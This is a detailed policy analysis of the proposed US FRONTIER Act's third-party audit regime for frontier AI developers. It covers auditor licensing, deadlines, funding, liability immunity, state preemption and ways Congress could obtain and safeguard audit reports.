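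Hammond is probably right that IVOs would devise new tests faster than a federal agency could write rules, but that does not qualify them to decide how much risk the public should bear. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, which could settle some of the value judgments in advance. But section 5, which covers IVOs, does not require the Under Secretary to review an IVO's report or reach a separate conclusion, so in practice the IVO's opinion might be the only one. Section 4, by contrast, requires a review of every incident report from a developer.

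### An assessment from start to finish

An IVO would decide how often to report, within the six-month limit. Suppose it finishes a report on 1 March and sends it to the Under Secretary and the developer. The report describes the IVO's methods, the material it reviewed, the weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends. A senior official of the IVO certifies that it is accurate and omits nothing material. The deadlines are then as follows:

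- By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
- By 22 March, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- By 31 March, the developer sends the Under Secretary the key findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

Sending the report to both parties at once would prevent the developer from holding it back or rewriting it. The bill does not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, however, and allowing this is reasonable because the developer could point out factual errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, recommends giving companies structured opportunities to make such corrections without undue influence on the conclusions. A requirement to keep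 every draft and the company's comments on it would let the Under Secretary check whether each change corrected a factual error.

The Under Secretary would already have the unredacted report, and the Attorney General could ask for it and its supporting material. If either of them, or a state attorney general who had opted in, thought too much had been redacted from the published version, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on the redactions.

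Now suppose that on 10 May the IVO concludes that further training has given the model a dangerous ability and that its March finding is no longer valid. It would have until 17 May to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer would have a week to reply to the IVO, and the IVO would have another week to give its opinion. The Under Secretary would receive the reply and the opinion by 7 June. If the IVO judged the catastrophic risk to be imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order restricting the model.

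The duty to publish covers only regular reports. The public could therefore keep relying on the March finding after the IVO abandoned it in May, until the next regular report came out, possibly as late as 1 October. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically if any assumption fails. A one-line public notice that an earlier finding no longer holds would do this without revealing any secrets.

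Auditors also depend on what a company wrote down when it made its decisions. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The July bill would require developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for five years. It would not require a company to record its reasons when it decides, for example, to start using a new model internally. An IVO that asked about that decision five months later might have only the staff's memories to rely on.

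### What happens if the safeguards are inadequate?

An auditor's findings would not automatically trigger any action. A developer would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to reply or misrepresenting the findings to the government, but not for replying on time and declining to fix a problem the auditor found.

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check whether the developer had made the corrections, but the assessment would only produce more information. The licensing rules must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase might let the Under Secretary order a fix, but it appears in a list of rules for IVOs, so a developer would have good grounds to contest that reading. The emergency power applies only to a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. If safeguards were inadequate but the danger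 was not yet imminent, the government would know about the problem but have no clear power to make the developer fix it.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and previously worked on responsible AI at Meta, warned in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She cited the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

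Publicity would put some pressure on a developer, since customers, insurers and investors could read the summary of an unfavourable assessment. But the developer writes that summary and makes the redactions. ARI proposes going much further, by halting development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. That would prevent a company from stalling until the decision no longer mattered, though a mistaken finding could hold up a safe product for months. Congress could instead have the Under Secretary rule, within a fixed time, on any serious weakness that a developer declines to correct. A public official would then be responsible for the decision.

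### Getting and losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, how it would keep them up to date, how it would follow up on corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate "to ensure" that the models it assessed had acceptable safeguards. If that requirement were read literally, no auditor could qualify for a licence, because an auditor cannot guarantee what a developer does.

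Auditors would also find it difficult to be independent. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at frontier companies or on contracts from them. The rules would have to require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and check their own staff for conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. The bill leaves that decision to the Under Secretary.

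Some work may require people private auditors cannot easily hire. According to MeriTalk, Representative Gottheimer, who wants the National Security Agency to review models before release, said on 17 November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. An IVO might need classified information to tell whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, and the July bill has no provision for giving IVO staff security clearances.

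The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, it seriously departed from that plan, it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or it failed in its duties. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer was at fault for not making it.

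This is the bill's strongest incentive for IVOs to be candid, because they protect themselves by putting weaknesses in writing. It will probably also lead them to pad their reports with every weakness they can think of. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would hold IVOs accountable mainly by revoking the licences of those whose clients turn out to be unsafe.

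The threat to revoke a licence would be credible only if other IVOs could take over. If two IVOs served the five or so companies in the top tier, revoking one licence could leave two or three developers without an auditor. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, but the civil penalties in section 5 apply only to developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence or face prosecution under the general false-statements law, but the bill provides no lesser sanction.

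The start-up rules also need work. A small IVO that could take on only one company would trigger the one-year deadline for every very large developer. If no other IVO followed within the year, the other developers would break the law through no fault of their own.

Even if the Under Secretary licensed an IVO on the day the rules came out, the first regular assessment might not arrive until two years after enactment. That allows 180 days for the rules, a year for the developer to retain an IVO and six months for the first report. The Government Accountability Office would have to give Congress its first yearly report on the IVO market after one year. The report would cover how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out and how independent they are, but at that point it could mostly describe applicants.

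### The developer chooses and pays

The July bill has each very large developer "retain" its IVO and names no other source of funding, so the developer would presumably choose and pay the IVO. The rule that an auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings appears only in the provision on compliance audits. The Under Secretary could extend it to IVOs, but that would not solve the main problem, which is that an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason not to upset it.

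The small number of clients makes this worse. If three IVOs divided five companies about evenly, each would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost an IVO half its income or all of it. Section 5 would not stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a critical report, or require the developer to tell the government why.

Under the bill, the IVO's findings go straight to the Under Secretary, who can order another assessment to reproduce them, and a lenient IVO risks losing its licence. These protections only work if someone in the Under Secretary's office can recognise a lenient report, which takes much the same expertise that the IVOs are there to supply.

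Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors should be "urgently explored". They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms.

ARI doubts that the market is ready and would introduce private verifiers in stages. At first, only the government would examine developers. Once enough IVOs were accredited, each developer would face two examinations in every area of risk, one by the government and one by an IVO of the developer's choice. Later, the developer would choose one IVO and the government would assign another. The government would still do some examinations itself, partly to compare its results with those of the IVOs.

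With two examiners, a lenient report would stand out beside a stricter one. But doubling the examinations would require many more experts in a field that has few. It would be cheaper for the Under Secretary to collect a fee from the very large developers, assign each of them an IVO for a fixed term, and pay the IVO from the fees. The companies would still bear the cost, but they could not dismiss an IVO for being critical. An administration could abuse this power by sending a lenient auditor to a company it favoured and a harsh one to a company it disliked. Assigning IVOs at random from those with the capacity and no conflict of interest would largely prevent that.

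### Immunity from lawsuits

If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, the IVO would be immune from almost all claims for loss under federal and state law. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To meet it, an IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so obvious and so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that never opened the test logs would be negligent, but that alone would not meet the definition. If a model the IVO had cleared attacked a port's computers on its own and caused $2 billion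 in damage without injuring anyone, the port could sue the developer but not the IVO, even if the IVO had committed deliberate fraud.

The sponsors had also included immunity in the June draft, and there is a serious case for it. Claims after a catastrophe, as the bill defines it, could easily exceed a young auditing firm's assets and insurance, and could bankrupt a careful but unlucky IVO as well as a careless one. That risk would keep many organisations out of the market, and those that entered might hedge everything they wrote.

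But the immunity depends only on whether the IVO held a licence when it made the assessment. Brundage and colleagues also favour protecting auditors from lawsuits, but only if the auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no liability gap. The July bill would leave such a gap. Losing a licence after a disaster is a poor substitute for liability, especially for a large consultancy that audits AI companies as a sideline.

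A narrower clause could protect IVOs that carried out their duties under section 5 and hold the rest liable for gross negligence, up to a fixed amount. Careful firms could then afford to enter the market, while careless ones would still risk having to pay damages. The July bill would give compliance auditors no immunity, although they answer an easier question and may be as small as IVOs.

### State audit rules

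The July bill would bar new state obligations on three subjects, including third-party auditing. A state could not newly require a developer to have its catastrophic-risk safeguards certified before a release, or to give an auditor access to its model weights, source code or test results for that purpose. A frontier developer too small to require a compliance audit would have no federal audit either, so nobody could require it to undergo one.

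The existing state laws require less than the two federal checks in one important respect. ARI credits the three states with frontier statutes, including Illinois with SB-315, for making developers publish their frameworks, but notes that the laws don't guarantee the frameworks are adequate. California's SB-53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill. Under the "floor preemption" in Trahan's revision, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, a state could impose stricter audits than the federal ones.

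### How much can an audit establish?

An audit can follow every rule and still prove little if the auditor has to take the company's word for most things. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from which readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves. The more an audit is meant to establish, the more the auditor needs to see. That may include a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, board papers and interviews with staff.

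| Level | How the auditor works | What it can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
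| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted than at AAL-2 | Company-wide conclusions with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Takes the least for granted | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test models or insure AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and could gain from a larger audit market. In discussing the upper levels, the paper concedes that no auditor can yet rule out serious deception by a frontier company, and this is more convincing because it goes against those co-authors' interests.

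On paper, an IVO's access would support an audit at about AAL-2. The IVO would see unredacted records, question staff and look at how the whole company manages risk. But it would have to ask for what it wanted, and a developer's registration would not list its models. If a company did not disclose an unreleased model, the IVO might find it through a discrepancy in the computing records or a remark from an employee, or might miss it. The compliance auditor would have similar access but could check only whether the company kept its own promises.

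Lau and colleagues expect Trahan's revision to include audits of recursive self-improvement. These would be particularly hard to carry out, because a written policy would not show whether staff check the research that AI systems do.

The IVO would also be limited to catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover everyday errors and social harms too, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. A September paper that Bogen co-wrote for CDT raises the concern that industry proposals for third-party assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Having an IVO assess these problems too would further stretch a small pool of experts, so separate auditors with different skills would probably assess them better.

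### What outside evaluators get today

Outside evaluators currently get much less access than the July bill would give them. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most third-party assessments used only public information and products. When developers did share non-public material, they usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. The developer could influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and whether anyone published the result. Someone who reads a favourable assessment therefore cannot tell whether the developer held back an unfavourable one.

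The leading companies now say they want more scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Microsoft has suggested similar ideas, Broadband Breakfast reports.

OpenAI also supports a legal requirement for independent audits. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a Washington roundtable that the company backs those in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Broadband Breakfast has since described the company as backing the bill, but a spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI had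 not endorsed all of it.

Companies may have mixed reasons for welcoming auditors. The CDT paper warns of capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they check, and of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers can't. The moat objection is weaker for the July bill than for most such rules, because only very large developers would need an IVO. Capture is the greater danger, because those developers would choose the IVOs and be the only customers required to use them.

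Broadband Breakfast writes that the FRONTIER Act would embed outside evaluators in the companies, but the July text is looser. It requires "ongoing assessment" and timely access on request, which an IVO could manage with regular visits. An evaluator who worked in the building every day might notice things that nobody would think to ask about, such as a team quietly using a new model or a safety test that staff had stopped running. But an evaluator who is there under a voluntary pledge has no statutory right of access and no statutory duty to report to the government. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring IVOs to keep staff on site at very large developers, with the access and reporting duties already in section 5.

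## What could Congress learn, and by what means?

Neither the compliance auditor nor the IVO would report to Congress. Congress would receive a few other reports under the July bill, but committees would probably learn more by using their existing powers to demand documents and testimony.

### What the July bill would send

The Under Secretary would report on critical safety incidents to Congress and the President by 1 January 2028, and every year after that. The House text limits the report to "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents the Under Secretary has reviewed, and bars it from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's safeguards or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

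Aggregation suits subjects with thousands of cases, such as workplace injuries, but frontier developers may report only a handful of incidents a year. If thieves copied model weights three times in 2028, twice from the same company, Congress might read only that there had been three thefts, and not learn that one company had a recurring problem or whether the Under Secretary had done anything about it. But if the report gave much more detail, people in the industry could guess which company it was. A confidential annex for the committees would avoid this problem, but the bill provides for an annex only to notices of emergency orders.

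GAO would report each year to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee. The report would describe the market for IVOs and recommend ways to protect their independence. GAO could write it without reading any IVO reports, so the committees might learn that there were enough independent auditors but not what those auditors were finding.

Congress would get the most detail about the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders. Within three days of issuing one, the Secretary would send a copy to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers, with the reasons and any technical assessment. The committees would see both final orders and provisional ones, which can last up to 45 days, and the bill does not provide for redacting their copies. The public would see only final orders, possibly redacted. Within a week of an order ending,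 the Secretary would tell the committees when and why it ended. The Secretary would also report twice a year on all the orders and any hearings or lawsuits that followed.

If an IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary declines to issue an order, the Secretary would probably not have to tell Congress. The twice-yearly report covers the "exercise of authority", which probably doesn't include a decision not to act. After a disaster, a committee would want to question that decision most. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to report every referral and the response to it.

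No clause in the bill gives Congress an unredacted compliance audit, an IVO report or a developer's quarterly summary of internal use. State attorneys general, by contrast, could opt in to receive IVO reports and referrals, though another clause mentions only the redacted version, so it is unclear how much they would see. The House also referred the bill to its science committee, according to LegiScan, but neither that committee nor the intelligence committees would receive any of the reports.

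Trahan's revision may not change this. Broadband Breakfast and Lau and colleagues describe its new terms on state law, incident reporting and audits, but neither mentions a new right of access for Congress.

### What a committee can demand anyway

A committee could obtain these documents even if the bill didn't mention committees. House and Senate committees can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents, on subjects within their jurisdiction. Since *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court has upheld Congress's power to compel testimony, provided the inquiry serves a legislative purpose. An inquiry into whether the law on AI safety needs changing would easily meet that requirement.

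The committee could subpoena the developer, the auditor or the Under Secretary. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and its auditor would not excuse either from complying. The July bill would require a large developer to keep the unredacted compliance audit for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years, so the audit should still exist.

Enforcing a subpoena is slow. The full chamber can vote to hold someone in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A committee can also sue, as the House Judiciary Committee did after it subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but it didn't question him until June 2021. House subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress, so a company or agency that stalls long enough may outlast the committee's majority. An AI company with government contracts and a public reputation to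 protect would probably negotiate sooner. The executive branch can hold out longer, particularly if the President claims executive privilege over the records.

Most inquiries therefore start with a letter and a request for a transcribed interview. Committee staff question the witness in private while a stenographer transcribes the conversation. The witness usually isn't under oath, but lying about something material is still a crime. Interviews suit technical subjects better than hearings, where each member typically gets five minutes to ask questions. A staff member with two hours could ask an engineer why a safety test stopped in April, and then request the email containing the order to stop it.

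Committees also compete for access to interviews. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects statements about the early-December interviews of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang over suspected evasion of chip export controls. Representative Jim Himes (D-Connecticut) complained that the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee had kept that committee out of the interviews. Representative Gregory Meeks (D-New York) wanted a public hearing as well as the interviews, saying that an interview "should not replace" one.

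Congress's easiest source may be the Under Secretary's files. FOIA, the law that lets anyone request agency records, exempts trade secrets and other sensitive material, but it provides that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". The July bill would exempt IVO reports from FOIA, which would keep them from journalists and competitors but give the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a committee.

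Two court cases involving the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) support this reading. In *Exxon v. FTC* (1978) and *FTC v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1980), companies tried to limit the commission's freedom to give Congress their confidential business records. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the commission could not use the presence of trade secrets as a reason to refuse a committee's request. The law at the time barred the commission from making trade secrets public, but the court did not consider sharing them with a committee to be public disclosure. It also held that courts must presume committees will handle such records responsibly.

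Congress then added a modest safeguard to the FTC's statute. When a committee requests material that a company has marked confidential, the commission must tell the company immediately. The company can't veto the request, but it can ask the committee to read the most sensitive pages in private. The July bill has no such rule, and adding one would not reduce Congress's access to the material.

The Under Secretary would have a somewhat better case for withholding incident reports and quarterly summaries, because the bill restricts them to "only personnel with a specific need to know". A committee could reply that Congress also needs to know, and the FTC cases would support that argument. The dispute might take months, but a sentence in the bill preserving committee access could prevent it.

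### A chair's letter and a member's letter

These rights belong to committees, which usually act through their chairs. The Justice Department holds that a member who writes to an agency on their own has no more right to its records than a member of the public. The appeals court in Washington took a broader view in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), but agencies generally follow the department. A member in the minority who wants an IVO report therefore depends on the chair's cooperation or the agency's goodwill.

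One exception is a 1928 law that requires executive agencies to give information to any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. In 2020 the same appeals court held that House members could sue when an agency refused. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, but vacated it in 2023 after the members dropped their case. It is uncertain whether a judge would enforce the law today.

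Letters to companies are weaker still. In November, Representative Delia Ramirez (D-Illinois) and 26 other House Democrats asked 12 technology contractors about their work for the Department of Homeland Security, according to Hendrix and Jackson. The contractors had no legal duty to answer. A similar letter from a committee chair in January would put more pressure on companies to answer, because the chair could follow it with a subpoena.

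### Why leaks by members are hard to punish

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. Courts also apply it to committee work and to aides who help with that work. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel called a subcommittee meeting and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected the senator and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

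If a member read out instructions for bypassing a biological-weapons filter at a hearing, the Speech or Debate Clause would protect them from prosecution and from a lawsuit by the developer. It would not protect them for secretly sending the instructions to a reporter, because that is not a legislative act. But prosecutors would have to show who sent the instructions, probably without the reporter's help, and could not use the member's legislative acts as evidence. Most of an IVO report would also be unclassified, which would rule out some of the charges used against leakers.

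Each chamber can discipline its own members by censuring them, removing them from committees or, with a two-thirds vote, expelling them. Members who leak information rarely face more than embarrassment. Senator Patrick Leahy gave up his seat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unclassified draft report on the Iran-Contra affair, but he stayed in the Senate for another 36 years. Committee staff risk more, because a chair can dismiss them the same day. That is a reason to let a few staff members read the most dangerous material and brief the members on what it means.

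### Three ways to read one report

Congress already has several ways of handling secrets. To compare them, suppose an IVO reports in March that a developer's biological-weapons filter failed in 30 of 100 attempts to get around it. An annex describes the method that worked. The report also says that the IVO found the same weakness the previous September and recommended a fix, which the developer has not made. The Under Secretary received both reports.

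**Intelligence briefings.** By law, the President must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Members and cleared staff read classified documents in secure rooms and leave them there. For the most sensitive covert operations, the President can limit notice to eight people: the party leaders of each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. A committee that wants to publish something secret must vote to do so and give the President five days to object. If the President objects, the full chamber can decide.

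If a similar rule covered IVO reports, the Under Secretary would brief a designated committee on the March findings. Its members could ask immediately what had happened since September, and the annex would never leave the secure room. But they could not freely discuss the briefing with colleagues on other committees, who might be drafting changes to the law. They would also depend on the Under Secretary to volunteer a report that makes the agency look bad. Restricting the briefing to eight busy leaders, who often attend without staff, would make it nearly useless for a technical subject.

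Tax returns are confidential by default, and a federal employee who leaks one can go to prison for up to five years. But under section 6103(f) of the tax code, the Treasury must provide any return on written request from the chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, the Senate Finance Committee or the Joint Committee on Taxation. Unless the taxpayer consents, the committee must be in closed session when it receives anything that identifies them. Each of these committees can appoint agents to examine the returns. Other committees first need a resolution from their chamber.

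With a comparable rule, the chair of House Energy and Commerce would write to the Under Secretary and receive both the September and the March reports. The chair could send a biosecurity specialist to read the annex, and then question the Under Secretary in closed session about the six months between the reports. This is better than a briefing because the committee chooses what to read. But it works only if the chair wants the information, and a chair from the President's party may prefer not to have it.

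The tax rule also lets a committee send what it obtains to the full chamber, which can make it public. In April 2019 the chair of Ways and Means requested six years of President Trump's returns. The Treasury refused, and the committee received them only in November 2022, after the Supreme Court declined to intervene. The committee voted 24 to 16 on party lines to release them, and published them four days before Republicans took over the House. For an IVO report, Congress could forbid publication of the annex until the developer had fixed the weakness. The Speech or Debate Clause would still protect a member who read the annex out, but committee staff would have a clear rule to follow.

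The Commerce Department's export-control law already contains a variant that handles some of this better. It requires the department to give companies' confidential licensing information to a committee with jurisdiction if either the chair or the senior minority member asks. The committee may release it only if the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. Since the Under Secretary would work in the same department, Congress could copy the clause into the FRONTIER Act almost word for word.

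Congress can get information through GAO, which has a general right to inspect federal agencies' records and must review a programme when a committee with jurisdiction asks it to. If an agency refuses access, GAO can make a formal demand, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue, although the President or the budget director can block a suit over certain records. GAO must keep the records as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties as agency staff for leaking them. GAO can audit bank supervisors' files but generally may not name an open bank in its reports.

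In the example, GAO's auditors would read both IVO reports and the Under Secretary's correspondence about them. They might tell the committees that the agency had failed for six months to pursue a serious weakness, without naming the developer or describing the bypass. They could also check whether the agency had treated other developers the same way, which a committee with one leaked report could not do. But a GAO review often takes a year or more, and the filter would be failing throughout.

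GAO's access to information would also be limited. Its general powers cover agency records, and it can compel a private company to produce documents only where another law or an agreement gives it access. The July bill would require GAO to report every year on how independent the IVOs are, but it gives GAO no right to inspect an IVO or a developer, so an IVO could refuse to show GAO its accounts.

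GAO seems the best choice for routine oversight, because it can compare cases over several years and its staff would not gain politically from a leak. A committee still needs a faster way to get information about a current danger. The export-control clause would provide one, especially if members read the report itself and left the technical annex to specialists.

### Who would check the Under Secretary?

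The best argument for giving Congress access to individual reports is that Congress would have to judge the regulator as well as the companies. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The Secretary alone would also decide whether to issue an emergency order. Aggregated statistics would not show whether the Secretary favoured a company. To find out, committees would have to compare what an auditor reported about that company with what the department did next.

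House Democrats are investigating possible favouritism at the Commerce Department, specifically whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions. Lau and colleagues also report that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records in November showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None of those chips had shipped as of May. The records do not prove favouritism, but they gave members of both parties something specific to ask the department about. Their release also embarrassed his own party's administration, so committee access does not serve only the opposition.

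Congress has often obtained this kind of evidence only after something went wrong, as in its inquiries into bank failures and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. If members could read auditors' findings about a weakness before it was fixed, they could press the agency to act before anyone was hurt.

The objections to wider access are serious. Congressional offices would be one more place for foreign spies to look for the reports. Developers might also be less open with their auditors if they expected members of Congress to read out the findings at a televised hearing. Auditors might then report their most serious findings by phone instead of in writing.

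Partisan pressure could even undermine enforcement. In *Pillsbury v. FTC* (1966), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against Pillsbury because senators had questioned commissioners closely about the case while it was pending. The July bill would give a developer an expedited hearing on a provisional emergency order, with a decision by the Secretary within 30 days. If a committee pressed the Secretary on how to rule during those 30 days, the developer could argue that the hearing had been unfair. Committees would be wiser to wait for the decision and then ask about it.

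Congress also has few people who could interpret a test of a frontier model. In 1995 it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions for more than 20 years. A science and technology team that GAO set up in 2019 does some of the same work, but it serves all of Congress and covers every technical subject. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) illustrates how widely members' attention is spread. At one House roundtable in April, they raised federal workers' use of chatbots, AI pornography, the war with Iran and the possible end of humanity. "I don't have faith in this institution," said Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, about Congress's ability to set sensible limits on AI.

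Congress could do much of this work without technical expertise. Few members could say whether 30 failures in 100 attempts is alarming for a biological-weapons filter, but they do not need to, because the IVO has already said that it is. Their job is to find out who knew about the weakness in September, what the Under Secretary did about it, and why the developer had still not fixed it by March. Congressional investigators routinely ask such questions. They would need a technical specialist mainly when the agency or the developer disputed the IVO's finding.

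### The committees of 2027

Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas in both chambers when the new Congress meets in January. Lau and colleagues report that the party's oversight plans cover chip exports, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Even without the FRONTIER Act, a committee could ask each leading developer for its incident records from 2026 and compare them with what the company told the public at the time.

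Congress may not examine AI safety incidents until after it has investigated Nvidia. In the final week of November, Nvidia dominated the plans that Hendrix and Jackson collected. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia, Lutnick and the Commerce Department. AP reports that Huang had already faced one private and one public hearing by early December. An inquiry of that size could occupy many of the staff who would otherwise read AI companies' incident records.

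It is also unclear which committee would take charge. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee on AI, a temporary panel the House can create for one subject. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, say some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen (D-Maryland) backed a joint committee on AI with members from both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus cannot do a committee's job, because a caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas.

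A select committee could start within weeks, and the House could give it subpoena power. But it would have to be renewed every two years, and its staff would need about that long to learn to read an IVO report. A joint committee would take longer to set up, since both chambers would have to agree, but it could keep its experts when a majority changed. The obvious model is the Joint Committee on Taxation, which has had a professional staff of economists and lawyers since the 1920s and whose chief of staff can request tax returns directly from the Treasury. The chief of staff of a joint committee on AI could have the same right to IVO reports, and would read each one as it arrived and tell members of both parties when a weakness had gone unfixed for too long.

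Without a committee of either kind, the two commerce committees, the two judiciary committees and perhaps several others would each make their own requests. Each would need its own experts and secure storage, and more people would hold copies of the same dangerous annex.

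## How would the law keep shared information confidential?

Whether a dangerous annex stays secret depends partly on which laws bind each person who holds a copy. The July bill has rules for redacting public versions and a clause on FOIA requests, but otherwise relies on older laws about trade secrets, lawsuits and state records. In the earlier example of the IVO report on a biological-weapons filter that failed in 30 of 100 attempts, the annex describes the method that got past the filter. According to the report, the developer left the weakness unfixed for six months.

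### What could a developer black out?

The developer could redact the published IVO report on much the same grounds as its own reports, such as protecting trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms or public safety. But section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives text allows this "only to the extent reasonably necessary". The annex clearly qualifies. The failure rate is harder to judge, because attackers could learn from it that the filter is worth testing, but customers could also learn that the filter works badly. None of the grounds covers the six months of inaction, which would only embarrass the developer.

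The developer would have to justify each redaction, but the bill doesn't say how specific the justification must be, so "removed to protect risk-prevention mechanisms" might be enough. The Under Secretary may write stricter standards but doesn't have to.

If a federal or state official disputes a redaction, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and may privately read the full report, which the IVO will already have sent to the Under Secretary's office. If a developer received the report on 1 March and published it on 31 March, an official who objected the next day would have a ruling by 1 May. The bill sets no deadline for publishing a corrected version, but an improper redaction violates section 5, so the developer would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day if an attorney general sued.

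Nobody outside government could start a review, so a journalist who suspected that a redaction hid an ignored warning would have to persuade an official to request a review. The Under Secretary would then decide whether the public could read about the warning, and might be someone who had failed to act on it.

The rules are looser for documents under section 4, which include safety frameworks, deployment reports and compliance audits. Section 4 lacks the "reasonably necessary" limit and has no procedure for disputes, even though most of a safety report could be said to describe "risk-prevention mechanisms". An attorney general could sue over an abusive redaction, but probably without having read the redacted passage.

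### Who would hold the full text?

Whether the Under Secretary would see the whole compliance audit depends on how two clauses of section 4 are read together. The audit clause provides only for a redacted report, but the general clause on redactions calls for an unredacted copy.

The Under Secretary would probably hold the full audit report, and could pass it to the Attorney General but would not have to. A developer could object that the specific rule on audits overrides the general one on redactions. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives that argument some support, since it mentions only the redacted audit report. But courts prefer a reading under which a company can obey both clauses, and a developer could do so by sending the redacted report to everyone and the full one to the Under Secretary alone.

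| Document | Under Secretary | U.S. Attorney General | State attorney general who opts in | FOIA exemption in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment report | Full | Public version | Public version | None |
| Compliance audit | Probably full | Redacted | Redacted | None |
| Critical safety incident report | Full | No right to a copy | Full | None |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Full | No right to a copy | Full | None |
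| Regular IVO report | Full | Redacted, full on request | Unclear | Yes |
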